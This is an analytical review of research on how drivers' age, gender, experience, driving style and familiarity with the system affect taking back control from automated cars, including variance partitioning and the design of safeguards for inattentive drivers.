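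Older drivers can be much less cautious when they have chosen a capable system. In the American insurers' survey of three brands, most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and 53 percent of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Being older therefore does little to prevent overreliance among people who wanted the technology and use it regularly.

The evidence that younger drivers are more willing to do other things is more consistent. Clark's younger drivers used their devices far more and expected to spend more time playing games in a Level 3 car. But this may reflect when people were born more than how old they are. Clark notes that in 2016 fewer older adults carried smartphones, and those who did had fewer apps to distract them. Someone who was 40 then and used a phone constantly may well still do so at 70, in 2046, when their reactions will have slowed. The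 next generation of older drivers could therefore be both slower to take over and more distracted. Researchers would have to follow the same people for decades, or repeat the same experiment with new participants every ten years or so, to separate the effects of age and generation.

Antin and colleagues' comparison group included nobody under 25, so it can't show how teenagers and students supervise Level 2 cars on real roads.

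### Why the results disagree

A review of 14 simulator studies found that older adults took back control less well than younger ones in five of them. Although five is a minority, it is about the number one would expect if age had a real, moderate effect. An experiment with 20 people in each group has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, so roughly five out of 14 such experiments would detect it. If age made no difference, one would expect fewer than one such result by chance, or somewhat more if each study tested several measures.

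The 129-study analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although single experiments can find a clear one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, older drivers took over 0.54 seconds later on average, across watching and reading. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that average takeover times in 520 published cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A comparison between studies could easily miss a 0.54-second difference because studies also differ in their tasks, alerts and hazards, which a comparison within one experiment holds constant.

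The way participants were recruited is another reason. Clark recruited some of the older drivers from a volunteer club and screened people for motion sickness, and Li and colleagues recruited through a group for older drivers. Both required participants to be active drivers. People who have noticed that their driving is getting worse are unlikely to volunteer for a test of it, so the older groups were probably healthier and more capable than average. This bias is less of a problem because people who have given up driving won't be taking over from automated cars. But automation could persuade some people to keep driving when they would otherwise have stopped, and the experiments provide little evidence about them.

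Few researchers have directly studied older drivers with cognitive decline. Hajian, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups*, compared ten older adults with normal cognition, ten who felt that their cognition had declined, and a third group with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. With ten people per group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

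"Older" and "younger" also mean different things in different studies. Clark compared groups with average ages of 70 and 20, a gap of 50 years. In the 2024 experiment with partial automation, the gap was 28 years. Li and colleagues' older group was aged 60 to 81. If abilities decline slowly until about 75 and faster afterward, an older group's average will mostly describe people who haven't reached the faster decline.

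Compensation makes comparisons harder still. If older drivers look up more often because they know they are slow, this may offset their slowness in experiments where the task lets them look up, but not in others. For the same reason, drivers may be unable to compensate when they most need to. Compensation also depends on drivers recognizing their own decline. In the Australian survey, 90 percent rated their driving as good or excellent. That may be accurate for this fairly healthy sample, but people whose judgment has declined may be less likely to notice the decline.

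Finally, averages don't show how much older drivers differ from one another. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of takeover time was 1.7 seconds among older drivers and 0.9 among younger ones, partly because reading slowed the older drivers much more. In an invented example where both groups take over in 3 seconds on average, with standard deviations of 1.6 seconds for older drivers and 0.8 for younger ones, an experiment would correctly report no difference between the averages. But about 11 percent of older drivers would need more than 5 seconds, compared with fewer than 1 percent of younger drivers (assuming the times follow a bell curve). Carmakers need to know about these slow drivers when they choose how much notice to give, but hardly any experiment is large enough to measure them.

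Because of this variation, Li and colleagues suggest that older drivers take a takeover test before using an automated car, then receive training based on the results. This would at least judge people by their performance rather than their age, although a single takeover is a noisy measure of anyone's ability.

### Men and women

The findings on gender are contradictory, and the differences are small. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction in level 3*, compared the 33 women and 43 men from the experiment with 20 seconds' notice in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Most measures showed no significant difference, but the researchers conclude that women did slightly better. Women reacted slightly faster, steered more steadily and had a smaller share of hasty takeovers, in which a driver moved the controls before being in position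 to drive.

That last difference is negligible. Women made 17 hasty takeovers in 132 attempts (12.9 percent) and men made 23 in 172 (13.4 percent). The paper gives the same totals, 17 and 23, for collisions and near misses, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Papers also differ in how they describe the findings of Muslim and colleagues. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that they found no significant effect of gender on takeover time, while Li and colleagues report that they found a significant effect on reaction time. These descriptions could both be true if takeover time and reaction time were measured separately, but someone who read only one of the papers would get the wrong impression.

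Surveys find clearer differences in attitudes. Li and colleagues cite several in which men were more willing than women to own or use automated cars and less worried about them. Men may therefore do more of the driving with automation on, and they were most of the owners in the Tesla interviews and in the insurers' surveys of Tesla and General Motors users. Researchers comparing misuse or crashes by gender would have to adjust for how much men and women each use automation before concluding who supervises the car better. With only 33 women and 43 men, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in takeover performance in either direction.

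## Driving experience, driving style and familiarity with the system

Years licensed, distance driven and experience with automation are different things, but studies often combine them or use one to stand in for another. Two people who passed their driving test five years ago may have driven 100,000 km and 5,000 km since then, and may never have used a car that steers itself.

Driving many miles gives people practice at handling a car and reading traffic. Using automation teaches them what a takeover request sounds like and what the car does when they touch the pedals. The number of years they have held a license shows only how long they have had to gain both kinds of experience.

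### Years and kilometers

Distance driven seems to matter more than years of driving. In *Response from Semi-Automated Vehicle Research Team*, a submission on Australia's proposed law for Level 3 cars, Robinson, Fard and colleagues (2024) report from their own simulator research that the main factor in a fast, safe takeover was having driven at least 20,000 km, while years of driving predicted performance poorly. Schnebelen and colleagues likewise found that annual mileage helped to predict who avoided a collision, while years since the driving test did not. But total and annual distance can differ. Someone who has driven 3,000 km a year for ten years has passed 20,000 km but has little recent practice.

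The 20,000 km threshold is less certain than the general link between experience and performance. If drivers improve gradually, any threshold will separate a weaker group from a stronger one, so a difference at 20,000 km doesn't show that performance changes sharply there. RMIT University's *Driverless cars are no place to relax, new study shows* adds that drivers below the threshold responded more slowly and less effectively, though not every experiment has found that novices are slower.

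### Equally fast but less steady

*Are novice drivers competent to take over control* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers had five or seven seconds to take over, with or without a visual task beforehand. The two groups did not differ significantly in takeover time or minimum time to collision, but the novices' evasive maneuvers were considerably less steady, mainly in speed control.

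With only 24 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate delay among novices. Even so, measuring only takeover time would have missed the clearest difference between the groups.

Experienced drivers took over more steadily than novices only if they had been able to watch the road. The visual task made their takeovers less steady but made little difference to the novices'. This may be because much of an experienced driver's skill lies in seeing how traffic is developing and adjusting early, which nobody can do while looking at a screen. If so, experience should help more at Level 2 than at Level 3, provided the Level 2 driver watches the road.

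*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found that experienced drivers were steadier. Its 25 experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower sideways acceleration than its 26 novices, whereas Chen and colleagues had found the difference mainly in speed control. The hazards may explain this, because a hazard that drivers avoid by braking will mostly reveal differences in braking. But researchers who measure steadiness in several ways are also more likely to find a difference in one of them by chance.

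Poor handling can last well beyond the takeover. Robinson and colleagues report that, for up to five minutes after taking over, some drivers spent 17 to 42 percent of their time outside their lane. Drivers were unaware that their driving had worsened, so they would have had no reason to slow down or take extra care.

### Practice with a traffic-jam system

Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*, examined recent practice with automation separately. Forty people used a simulated car that drove itself at up to 60 km/h. After five minutes, it came up behind traffic moving at 20 km/h, while the next lane was still flowing freely. Each person tried four versions of the system:

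- The car slowed down and left the driver to decide what to do.
- The car suggested that the driver take over and change lanes.
- The car offered to change lanes itself if the driver approved.
- The car announced that it would change lanes in six seconds unless the driver pressed a button.

The half of the drivers who had used automated driving in the previous three months reacted faster to the slow traffic. Average reaction times ranged from 4.7 to 10.8 seconds. The fastest group was older women with practice whose car suggested a lane change, and the slowest was younger men without practice whose car suggested nothing. Each average comes from only five people. The situation was not an emergency, because a driver who did nothing would have continued safely at 20 km/h. The times therefore measure how quickly people decided what to do, which may have little to do with how quickly they would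 avoid a crash.

The experiment can't separate the effect of driving experience from that of age because the researchers treated the two as a single factor. Drivers under 45 had held a license for 1 to 24 years, and those over 45 for more than 25. The researchers therefore grouped drivers with one year of experience together with those who had 20.

The published statistics can't all be correct, either. The tests imply that practice accounted for about 49 percent of the variation between drivers, gender for 46 percent, and age and years licensed for 42 percent. The subgroups were equal in size, so these shares shouldn't overlap, yet they add up to about 137 percent. The results section also reports a significant effect of gender on reaction time, while the discussion reports no significant difference, which probably explains why later papers describe the finding in opposite ways. Practice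 may well speed up reactions, but this experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

### Do novices rely on assistance too much?

New drivers have more to gain from a car that steers itself, and they may know less about what can go wrong. He and Donmez (2019), in *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether they are also more easily distracted. Thirty-two people drove a simulator manually, and about four months later another 32 used a simulated Level 2 system. Half of each group had a touchscreen task, similar to searching for a song, that they could do whenever they liked. Novices had been licensed for less than three years and had driven less than 10,000 km in the past year. Experienced drivers had been licensed for at least eight years and had driven more than 20,000 km in the past year.

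Novices and experienced drivers tapped the screen about equally often when driving manually. With automation, novices tapped it 58 percent more often, although each group had only eight people and the true difference could be anywhere from 7 to 133 percent. Experienced drivers looked at the screen more often but more briefly than novices, and they made 62 percent fewer glances of more than two seconds across manual and automated driving.

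The novices were clearly more distracted, but experience may not be the reason. The novices who had both the task and the automation were 21 on average, compared with 37 for the experienced drivers, and younger people tend to use devices more anyway. The result also isn't direct evidence of overreliance. The automation had failed once during practice, but it handled every event in the test drives, so drivers were right to rely on it there.

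In *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, He, DeGuzman and Donmez studied how well the same 32 Level 2 drivers anticipated events. In one scenario, a line of cars closed in on a slow tractor, and the researchers recorded whether drivers acted or prepared to act before the car directly ahead braked. A driver might act by braking, for example, or prepare by hovering a finger over the button that switches off the automation.

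Drivers responded early in 38 of 128 encounters. The odds of an early response were almost three times as high for experienced drivers as for novices, or roughly two in five encounters compared with one in five. But experienced drivers did not look at the warning signs for significantly longer, so they may have understood them better. When the researchers counted only actions, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

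The evidence on trust is weaker. Novices scored a point higher on a five-point complacency questionnaire, but the questionnaire was a version of the 1993 scale, which hardly predicted how often people intended to check automation. Novices did not report significantly more trust in the system they had just used.

Studies of teenagers add limited evidence. *Impact of Vehicle Automation on Young Drivers' Distraction*, a doctoral thesis, observed 12 young drivers and found that they continued with other tasks unless something interrupted them. It concerned Level 3 automation, which allows drivers to look away from the road, and its second experiment, with 24 teenagers, compared types of alert rather than age groups.

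University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The challenges with younger drivers and autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports that novices under 19 became tired sooner than experienced middle-aged drivers during long periods of automated driving. Here too, the groups differed in both age and experience, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone. The article also describes young people as more trusting of technology, but the experiment it reports measured fatigue, not trust.

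Researchers at UMass are testing whether a classroom-style course or a simulator program can reduce teenagers' overreliance on driver assistance. The project is due to end in December 2026. Its simulator sessions should give more direct evidence because they include planned failures of the assistance while some of the teenagers are distracted.

### Learning to drive with assistance

Another worry is that people who learn in highly assisted cars will never become good at driving without help. In an IIHS survey reported by eDriving, parents worried that features such as blind-spot monitoring could prevent teenagers from learning the basics, but also knew that the features might save them from a crash. A car that steers itself takes away much more practice than these features, which mostly give warnings.

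A new driver who covers 10,000 km a year reaches 20,000 km in two years. If the car steers for half the distance each year, and the driver learns nothing about handling during that half, getting the same handling experience takes four years. Four years is probably too pessimistic, because a Level 2 driver who watches the road still learns how traffic behaves, although one who spends that time on a phone learns neither that nor handling.

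This loss of skill is feared but has not yet been shown. The Toronto experiments by He and Donmez can't test it, because 14 of the 16 novices in the Level 2 group had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. A proper test would compare the manual driving of people who learned with assistance to that of people who learned without it. Assigning learners to cars at random would be best, since families who buy newer cars may also pay for more lessons.

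Robinson and colleagues recommend that people ideally drive 20,000 km before using Level 3 and keep driving manually afterward so that their skills don't fade. Their experiment gives some support to the first recommendation. The second is a reasonable precaution, but it is based on a general expectation that unused skills decline.

### Taking over in one's usual style

Steering and braking after a takeover request is ordinary manual driving, so people might be expected to do it in their usual way. De Winter and colleagues tested this with 38 Porsche employees aged 40 or under, half of whom were 20 or younger. In three manual sessions in a simulator, they overtook trucks on a highway, followed a car on a rural road, and drove a course with curves and narrow stretches. In a later session, usually on another day, they watched a comedy series while the car drove itself at 130 km/h. They received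 six requests to take over because of roadworks in their lane, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds' notice.

| Manual driving | After the takeover request | Correlation | With experience removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of lane change | Duration of lane change | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Following distance, highway | Lowest speed | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| Following distance, rural road | Lowest speed | −0.45 | −0.54 |
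| Following distance, highway | Minimum time to collision | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Following distance, rural road | Minimum time to collision | 0.43 | 0.44 |

People who changed lanes quickly in manual driving also did so after a takeover. Those who kept a longer distance from the car in front braked more and left more room before the roadworks.

The last column shows the correlations after the researchers controlled for driving experience, measured by a questionnaire. The correlation for lane changes fell because experienced drivers changed lanes more gradually in both sessions. The correlations with following distance didn't weaken, so they reflect something other than driving experience.

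The link between following distance and braking for roadworks is better evidence of a lasting style than the strongest correlation, which is between the two lane-change measures. Both lane-change measures come from the same simulated Porsche, which responded sharply to steering, so someone who struggled with it would have made abrupt lane changes in both sessions. Following distance and braking for roadworks are different behaviors, so the link between them is harder to attribute to the simulator. A general preference for larger safety margins would explain it.

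Following distance on the rural road predicted lowest speed about equally well with 5, 7 and 20 seconds' notice (−0.44, −0.48 and −0.45). Drivers seem to have kept their usual habits even when they had to hurry, although De Winter and colleagues had expected short notice to test mainly skill and long notice to reveal style.

The time drivers took to put their hands on the wheel, which is more like a reflex, was not strongly related to their driving style. Researchers who study only takeover time are therefore measuring the part of a takeover that is least related to how someone normally drives.

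With fewer than 40 people, these correlations are imprecise. The true correlation for lane changes, estimated at 0.48, could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.7. The manual and automated sessions were a median of one day apart, so the experiment doesn't show that driving style persists for months. However, de Winter and colleagues cite driver-training research in which it was stable over time.

Other experiments link manual driving habits to takeover performance. In *Effect of Drivers' Acceptance Level of Car-following Risk on the Takeover Performance* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), drivers who accepted less risk when following another car reacted sooner and had a lower risk of collision when they took over after monitoring the automation. In *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020), drivers at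 high risk of crashing were slower to brake than those at lower risk.

In an earlier experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, 8 aggressive drivers braked less severely after a takeover than 12 regular drivers, which surprised the researchers. This could mean that aggressive drivers handle emergencies better. But in the Porsche experiment, people who normally followed closely braked less and left smaller margins, which suggests they were accepting more risk.

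Driving style may also affect whether people intervene. In another experiment, cited by de Winter and colleagues, Matsumuro and colleagues found that methodical drivers overrode adaptive cruise control more often than others, especially when there was little danger. This situation is closer to Level 2, where nobody tells the driver when to act.

### Drivers who already know the system

Participants who have used automation before an experiment are partly self-selected. Many chose to buy it, and people who disliked it may have stopped using it. The participants' behavior therefore reflects the kind of people they are as well as what they have learned.

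Drivers familiar with automation seem to take over faster. Wu and colleagues report that people with less experience of automated driving are slower to take over, which fits the result for practice in the traffic-jam experiment. But familiar drivers may also pay less attention. Virginia Tech's transportation institute (VTTI) analyzed two studies of Level 2 cars on real roads and found that drivers who had used such systems before were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the automation on as with it off.

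Familiarity with the car may be mistaken for familiarity with the automation. The Utah commuters grew more distracted whether or not they were using the automation, and AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) suggests that they may simply have become more comfortable multitasking in the borrowed cars.

Faster reactions may not make up for watching the road less. Suppose a familiar driver responds half a second sooner after noticing a hazard, but looks away for four seconds at a time instead of two. If a hazard appears while the driver is looking away, the familiar driver will notice it after two seconds on average instead of one, and so will respond half a second later. At Level 3, the takeover request should draw the driver's eyes back to the road, so familiarity is more likely to help. At Level 2, where there may be no request, familiarity could make a driver less safe.

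## How much depends on the driver and how much on the situation

A driver who needs four seconds to take back control may be slow in general, may be facing a confusing scene, or may have glanced away just as the alert sounded. Traits can help explain general slowness, but not a badly timed glance. How well any trait can predict takeovers therefore depends on how consistently drivers differ from one another.

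### Splitting the variation

To separate the driver's effect from the situation's, researchers have the same people take back control several times and split the variation in the results into three parts. The driver part is how much average results differ from one driver to another. The situation part is how much they differ between situations, such as an empty road and a blocked lane in heavy traffic. The remainder is everything else, including where the driver happened to be looking and measurement error.

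Statisticians measure each part as a variance (the square of the standard deviation), because the variances of independent parts add up to the total variance. In an invented example, differences between drivers contribute 0.4 seconds squared to the variance in takeover time, differences between situations contribute 0.8, and the remainder is 0.8. The total is 2.0, so drivers account for 20 percent of it.

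The intraclass correlation is the driver variance divided by the sum of the driver variance and the remainder, which here is 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.33. It leaves out the situation variance, so it measures how similar two takeovers by the same driver are after adjusting for the situation. It is also the reliability of a single takeover as a measure of that driver.

The highest correlation any trait can have with a single takeover is the square root of the reliability, here about 0.58. Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted every driver's long-run average would not exceed this, because much of what happens in one takeover is luck. The maximum would fall to about 0.45 if researchers mixed different situations without adjusting for them.

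Averaging several takeovers per driver raises the highest possible correlation. With six takeovers, the remainder shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.13 and the reliability rises to 0.75, so the correlation can be at most about 0.87.

These shares depend on the experiment. If every takeover happened in the same situation, the same drivers would account for 33 percent of the variation. If the variance between situations were as high as 3.2, the drivers' share would fall to 9 percent. Recruiting only students would probably also reduce the drivers' share, because students are more alike than drivers in general.

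The driver part also includes temporary states as well as stable traits. Most experiments record all of a person's takeovers on one day, so someone who slept badly may be slow in all of them. If half of the driver variance in the example came from such states, the ceiling on the correlation between a stable trait and a single takeover would drop from 0.58 to 0.41.

### What changes the average takeover time

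The strongest evidence on the effect of the situation comes from the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. These studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for one group of people in one condition, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how much the average takeover time changed when a study compared two conditions directly.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
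|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device instead of doing no other task | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Other traffic instead of none | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |

The result for traffic is based on five studies at most. The effect of available time also appears across studies, with shorter average takeover times in more urgent situations (r = −0.44). Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who have more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A slow takeover may therefore mean only that the driver saw no need to hurry.

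Age is the main driver characteristic in the analysis. Studies with older participants reported slower takeovers (r = 0.22), but the six studies that compared older and younger people directly found no consistent difference. Part of the correlation probably arises because studies with older participants tended to use less urgent situations, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.1 between age and takeover time.

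Averaging over a group removes most of the differences between its members, so the driver can matter more than group averages suggest. In the invented example, the situation accounts for 40 percent of the variation between single takeovers. It would account for 93 percent of the variation between averages of 20 drivers each, although the drivers would differ just as much.

When the average takeover time was longer, the times also varied more (r = 0.82). Giving people more time therefore increases the differences between takeovers, but we can't tell from the standard deviation whether some people are always slow or everyone is sometimes slow. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, whom a safety engineer would most want to know about.

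### The same drivers over several takeovers

Two doctoral theses from TUM come closer to an answer because they analyze individual takeovers. They use mixed models, which estimate both the effects of the situation and how far each driver's results are consistently above or below what the situation predicts.

*Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (Gold, 2016) combined data from six simulator experiments, covering 753 takeovers by 203 people. The basic model predicted each result from factors such as the time budget, the lane, traffic density, the number of earlier takeovers and the driver's age. Gold then added a separate adjustment for each driver and checked how much more of the variation the model explained.

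*Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Radlmayr, 2020) analyzed 299 takeovers by 84 people from two experiments in the same simulator. Drivers always had seven seconds to take over, but the situation varied between a crash site, a construction site and a highway interchange.

| | Intraclass correlation (Radlmayr) | Variation explained without driver adjustments (Gold) | Variation explained with them (Gold) | Approximate intraclass correlation (Gold) |
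|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.18 | 35% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Strength of braking | 0.60 | 35% | 74% | 0.5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.09 | 20% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.05 | 51% | 73% | 0.3 |

Gold did not report intraclass correlations. The last column gives estimates calculated from the two columns before it, assuming that the model adjusted for drivers in the standard way. For takeover time, the driver adjustments explained 34 percent of the variation that the basic model left unexplained. This overstates how consistent drivers were, because each person took over only three or four times on average, so some of the apparent differences between drivers are due to chance. Allowing for this gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.2.

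The two theses agree fairly well on takeover time. Radlmayr's figure rises to 0.26 without four drivers who had an unusually large influence on the model. Three of them each had one takeover of about six seconds. There is no good reason to leave these drivers out, since a rare six-second takeover may be what causes a crash. With 84 drivers, the true value could be between about 0.06 and 0.30.

In Radlmayr's model, drivers' average takeover times had a standard deviation of 0.37 seconds. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds sooner at the crash site than at the construction site, and 0.78 seconds sooner at the interchange. Both differences are larger than the gap between an average driver and one slower than about five out of six others, which is 0.37 seconds.

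Braking depends much more on the driver. Some drivers braked hard in almost every takeover, while three of the 84 never braked. Drivers also differed in how they changed their braking between situations, so the effects of driver and situation don't simply add up. A driver who brakes gently for roadworks may brake harder than most for a crash. Radlmayr sorted braking and sideways acceleration into low, medium and strong, so the intraclass correlations for these two measures aren't strictly comparable with those for takeover time and time to collision.

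Radlmayr's and Gold's theses disagree about how much time to collision and sideways acceleration depend on the driver. Radlmayr found almost no consistent differences between drivers in either, and suggested that the road layout and traffic made it clear when to steer, whereas braking depended more on personal judgment. People who tended not to brake didn't necessarily steer more sharply to make up for it, and although drivers differed greatly in how they braked, this didn't seem to affect their safety margins. Gold's results suggest that some people do keep larger margins than others.

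For time to collision, the gap between 0.05 and about 0.3 is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that Gold combined six experiments. If people in one experiment received slightly different instructions, the effect could appear in the model as a difference between drivers. Radlmayr's experiments were more alike, but they included many takeovers at a construction site where nobody had to change lanes, so drivers had less opportunity to differ in how they steered.

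There were only nine collisions, too few for Radlmayr to model properly, but two drivers had six of them. If every takeover had been equally risky, the chance that any two drivers would have at least six between them would be less than 1 in 10,000. A measure like time to collision can therefore show little consistent difference between most drivers even if a few are much more likely to crash.

### When the steering fails without warning

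Both theses studied takeovers that followed a request. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues studied failures without an alert, which are closer to what a Level 2 driver has to catch. At the University of Leeds, drivers watched a simulated car steer itself around a bend. In each 15-second trial, a steering error made the car drift, sometimes so slowly that it hardly mattered and sometimes fast enough to leave the lane within a few seconds. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

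The researchers measured the safety margin when the driver responded, which is how much longer the car would have taken to leave the lane if nobody had steered. For every extra second that a failure allowed, drivers waited about 0.64 seconds longer, which left about 0.36 seconds of extra margin. Drivers in the pooled studies also took longer to respond when they had more time.

Each person faced the same four failures six times, so the researchers could separate a driver's own inconsistency from differences between drivers. They then modeled how widely new drivers' safety margins would vary. Within a given type of failure, about 61 percent of the predicted spread came from variation within the same driver and about 35 percent from differences between drivers. Uncertainty in the model's estimates accounted for the rest.

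These percentages aren't comparable with the intraclass correlations from Munich, because they divide up the standard deviation (relative to the average margin), not the variance. But they do show that the remaining variation is not only due to poorly controlled experiments. The same person, watching the same bend and facing the same fault, responds sooner on one occasion than on another. Mole and colleagues argue that predictions based on averages hide this variation, and that safety assessments should use the whole range of responses. They also warn that their sample was small.

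The experiment probably understates how much drivers differ on real roads. Every trial included a steering error, so everyone had a reason to watch closely, and nobody could get bored or pick up a phone. The experiment therefore measured differences in how people respond when they already expect an error, but not in how closely they watch for one.

### Thirteen characteristics and one rating

Consistent differences between drivers are useful for prediction only if there is a way to identify the slow drivers. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) tested whether a questionnaire can do this in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*. They analysed 479 takeovers from the Delft experiment with the memory game, in which each of the 57 people took over nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of the game.

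Age, gender and the questionnaire on skill and style gave 13 characteristics for each driver. After each takeover, drivers rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. The difference between the two ratings is the driver's perceived spare capacity.

The researchers trained a machine-learning program on some of the takeovers and tested it on the rest.

| Information given to the program | Variation in takeover time explained | Typical error |
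|---|---|---|
| 13 characteristics | 1.2% | 1.30 s |
| Perceived spare capacity | 13.2% | 1.22 s |
| Both | 13.7% | 1.21 s |

Once the program had the rating of spare capacity, the 13 characteristics added no significant accuracy, and on their own they were almost useless. The test may even have overstated their value, because the researchers seem to have split the data by takeover rather than by driver. The program could then have identified individual drivers by their combination of answers and learned how fast they usually were, which it couldn't do for a driver who wasn't in the data.

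The rating had a bigger advantage, because drivers gave it after the takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. One statement they rated was "I responded to the takeover request promptly", which is close to reporting the takeover time itself. Perceived spare capacity may help to explain why a takeover was slow, but a rating given afterwards couldn't have predicted it. A car that adjusted its time budget to the driver would need to estimate spare capacity beforehand, perhaps from eye movements or heart rate, and this experiment didn't test whether that works.

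Liang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and takeover time. This looks much stronger than the 13 percent in the table, again because of averaging. The correlation was calculated from average takeover times at each level of spare capacity, while the 13 percent is based on single takeovers. Drivers who reported one more point of spare capacity took over 0.33 seconds sooner on average, but individual takeovers varied widely around that average.

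The researchers conclude that characteristics affect takeover time indirectly, by changing how much spare capacity drivers feel they have. The 13 characteristics did explain 20 percent of the variation in spare capacity, slightly more than the 18 percent explained by traffic and the memory game. Trust and an anxious takeover style were the most useful of the 13. If characteristics affected takeover time only this way, they should explain about 20 percent of 13 percent, or just under 3 percent, of its variation. The program's 1.2 percent isn't far below that.

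However, the link between characteristics and spare capacity could come from how people fill in forms. People who describe themselves as anxious on one form may also rate their spare capacity as low on another, regardless of what happens during the drive. Takeover time doesn't depend on how people fill in forms, so it is a stricter test of whether the characteristics matter.

### Consistent differences that traits don't explain

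The Munich theses found that drivers differ consistently, while the Delft experiment found that 13 characteristics explain almost nothing. These findings can both be true because an intraclass correlation shows how much drivers differ for any reason, including reasons nobody has measured. A trait can explain only the part of that difference it is related to.

Radlmayr's intraclass correlation for takeover time was 0.18, so even a perfect measure of each driver could explain only 18 percent of the variation left after adjusting for the situation. A trait that correlated 0.3 with drivers' true averages, a respectable figure in personality research, would explain 9 percent of that 18 percent, or 1.6 percent of the remaining variation. Several such traits together would explain more, but only if they didn't overlap.

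Liang and colleagues do not report an intraclass correlation, so their low figure could also mean that these 57 people hardly differed in takeover time. Braking gives clearer evidence that measured traits can miss real differences. Radlmayr found large, consistent differences in how hard people braked, but none of the four characteristics tested (sex, age, annual mileage and self-rated driving style) significantly predicted them. Only age predicted takeover time, which fell in the model by about a tenth of a second for every additional ten years of age.

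The way people normally drive may well explain why some brake hard time after time, since de Winter and colleagues found that the distance people keep from the car in front predicts how much they brake after a takeover. The drivers' state on the day could also explain it, because neither thesis can distinguish people who always brake hard from people who were nervous that afternoon. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the same drivers again a few weeks later.

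Low reliability also helps explain why studies of traits so often disagree. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a single takeover has a reliability of 0.18, a true correlation of 0.5 between the trait and takeover performance will appear as about 0.19. To detect a correlation that small four times out of five, a study needs roughly 215 drivers, more than almost any simulator study has tested.

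At a reliability of 0.18 per takeover, a researcher would need about 14 takeovers per driver to reach 0.75. But people were a full second faster on average the second time, so most of those takeovers would show how practiced drivers perform, and few owners of Level 3 cars will get that much practice. Braking is a more promising outcome for research on traits, because a single takeover already shows fairly well how someone tends to brake.

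### Drivers choose part of the situation

In an experiment, a phone in the driver's hand counts as part of the situation because the researcher put it there. On the road, drivers choose whether to pick up a phone, so the 1.33 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report for handheld devices would partly be a difference between people who do and people who don't.

This could change the split considerably. Suppose half the drivers in the invented example always hold a device while the car drives and the other half never do. A difference of 1.33 seconds between the two halves would add about 0.44 to the driver variance and raise the drivers' share of the total from 20 to 34 percent, even if everyone's reactions stayed the same. Drivers also choose how fast to travel, whether to use the automation in heavy traffic and whether to set off when they are tired.

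Drivers' choices matter even more at Level 2, where they can stop watching the road at any time. To include their willingness to watch in the split between driver and situation, researchers would have to let people use their own cars as they like. They would also have to record enough takeovers by each person, in similar enough situations, to tell a habit from bad luck.

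## Building safeguards for the least attentive drivers

A carmaker can't control who drives its cars or how well they have slept. A system that is safe with a typical driver may be unsafe on a small share of trips, which adds up to many trips across a million cars.

### Why the average is the wrong target

The mean takeover time across the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled was 2.72 seconds. Suppose individual takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with an illustrative standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of slow responses.

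| Share of takeovers begun | Time since the request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s |
| 95% | 5.5 s |
| 99% | 7.9 s |
| 99.9% | 11.7 s |

A time budget of seven seconds would then be too short for 1.8 percent of takeovers. A driver who responds after 6.9 seconds is hardly better off, with only 0.1 seconds left to avoid the hazard.

If a safeguard left the mean takeover time at 2.7 seconds but cut the standard deviation to 1 second, 0.2 percent of takeovers would take longer than seven seconds, about an eighth as many as without the safeguard.

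If consistent differences between drivers accounted for a fifth of the variation in takeover time, roughly what the two Munich theses found, the slowest tenth of drivers would make about 40 percent of the takeovers that exceed seven seconds. The other 60 percent would come from the remaining drivers on a bad occasion. A safeguard therefore has to work for ordinary drivers at their worst as well as for the few who are often inattentive.

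Giving everyone more warning helps only up to a point. To give 11.7 seconds' notice at 130 km/h, a car would have to detect the hazard about 420 meters away, and drivers tend to respond later when they have more time. Past that point, the car has to work safely even if the driver doesn't respond at all.

### Who slips through at each step

In a typical Level 2 car, a sensor estimates whether the driver is attentive. If a lapse lasts longer than a set limit, the car gives escalating warnings, slows to a stop, and prevents the driver from switching driver assistance back on.

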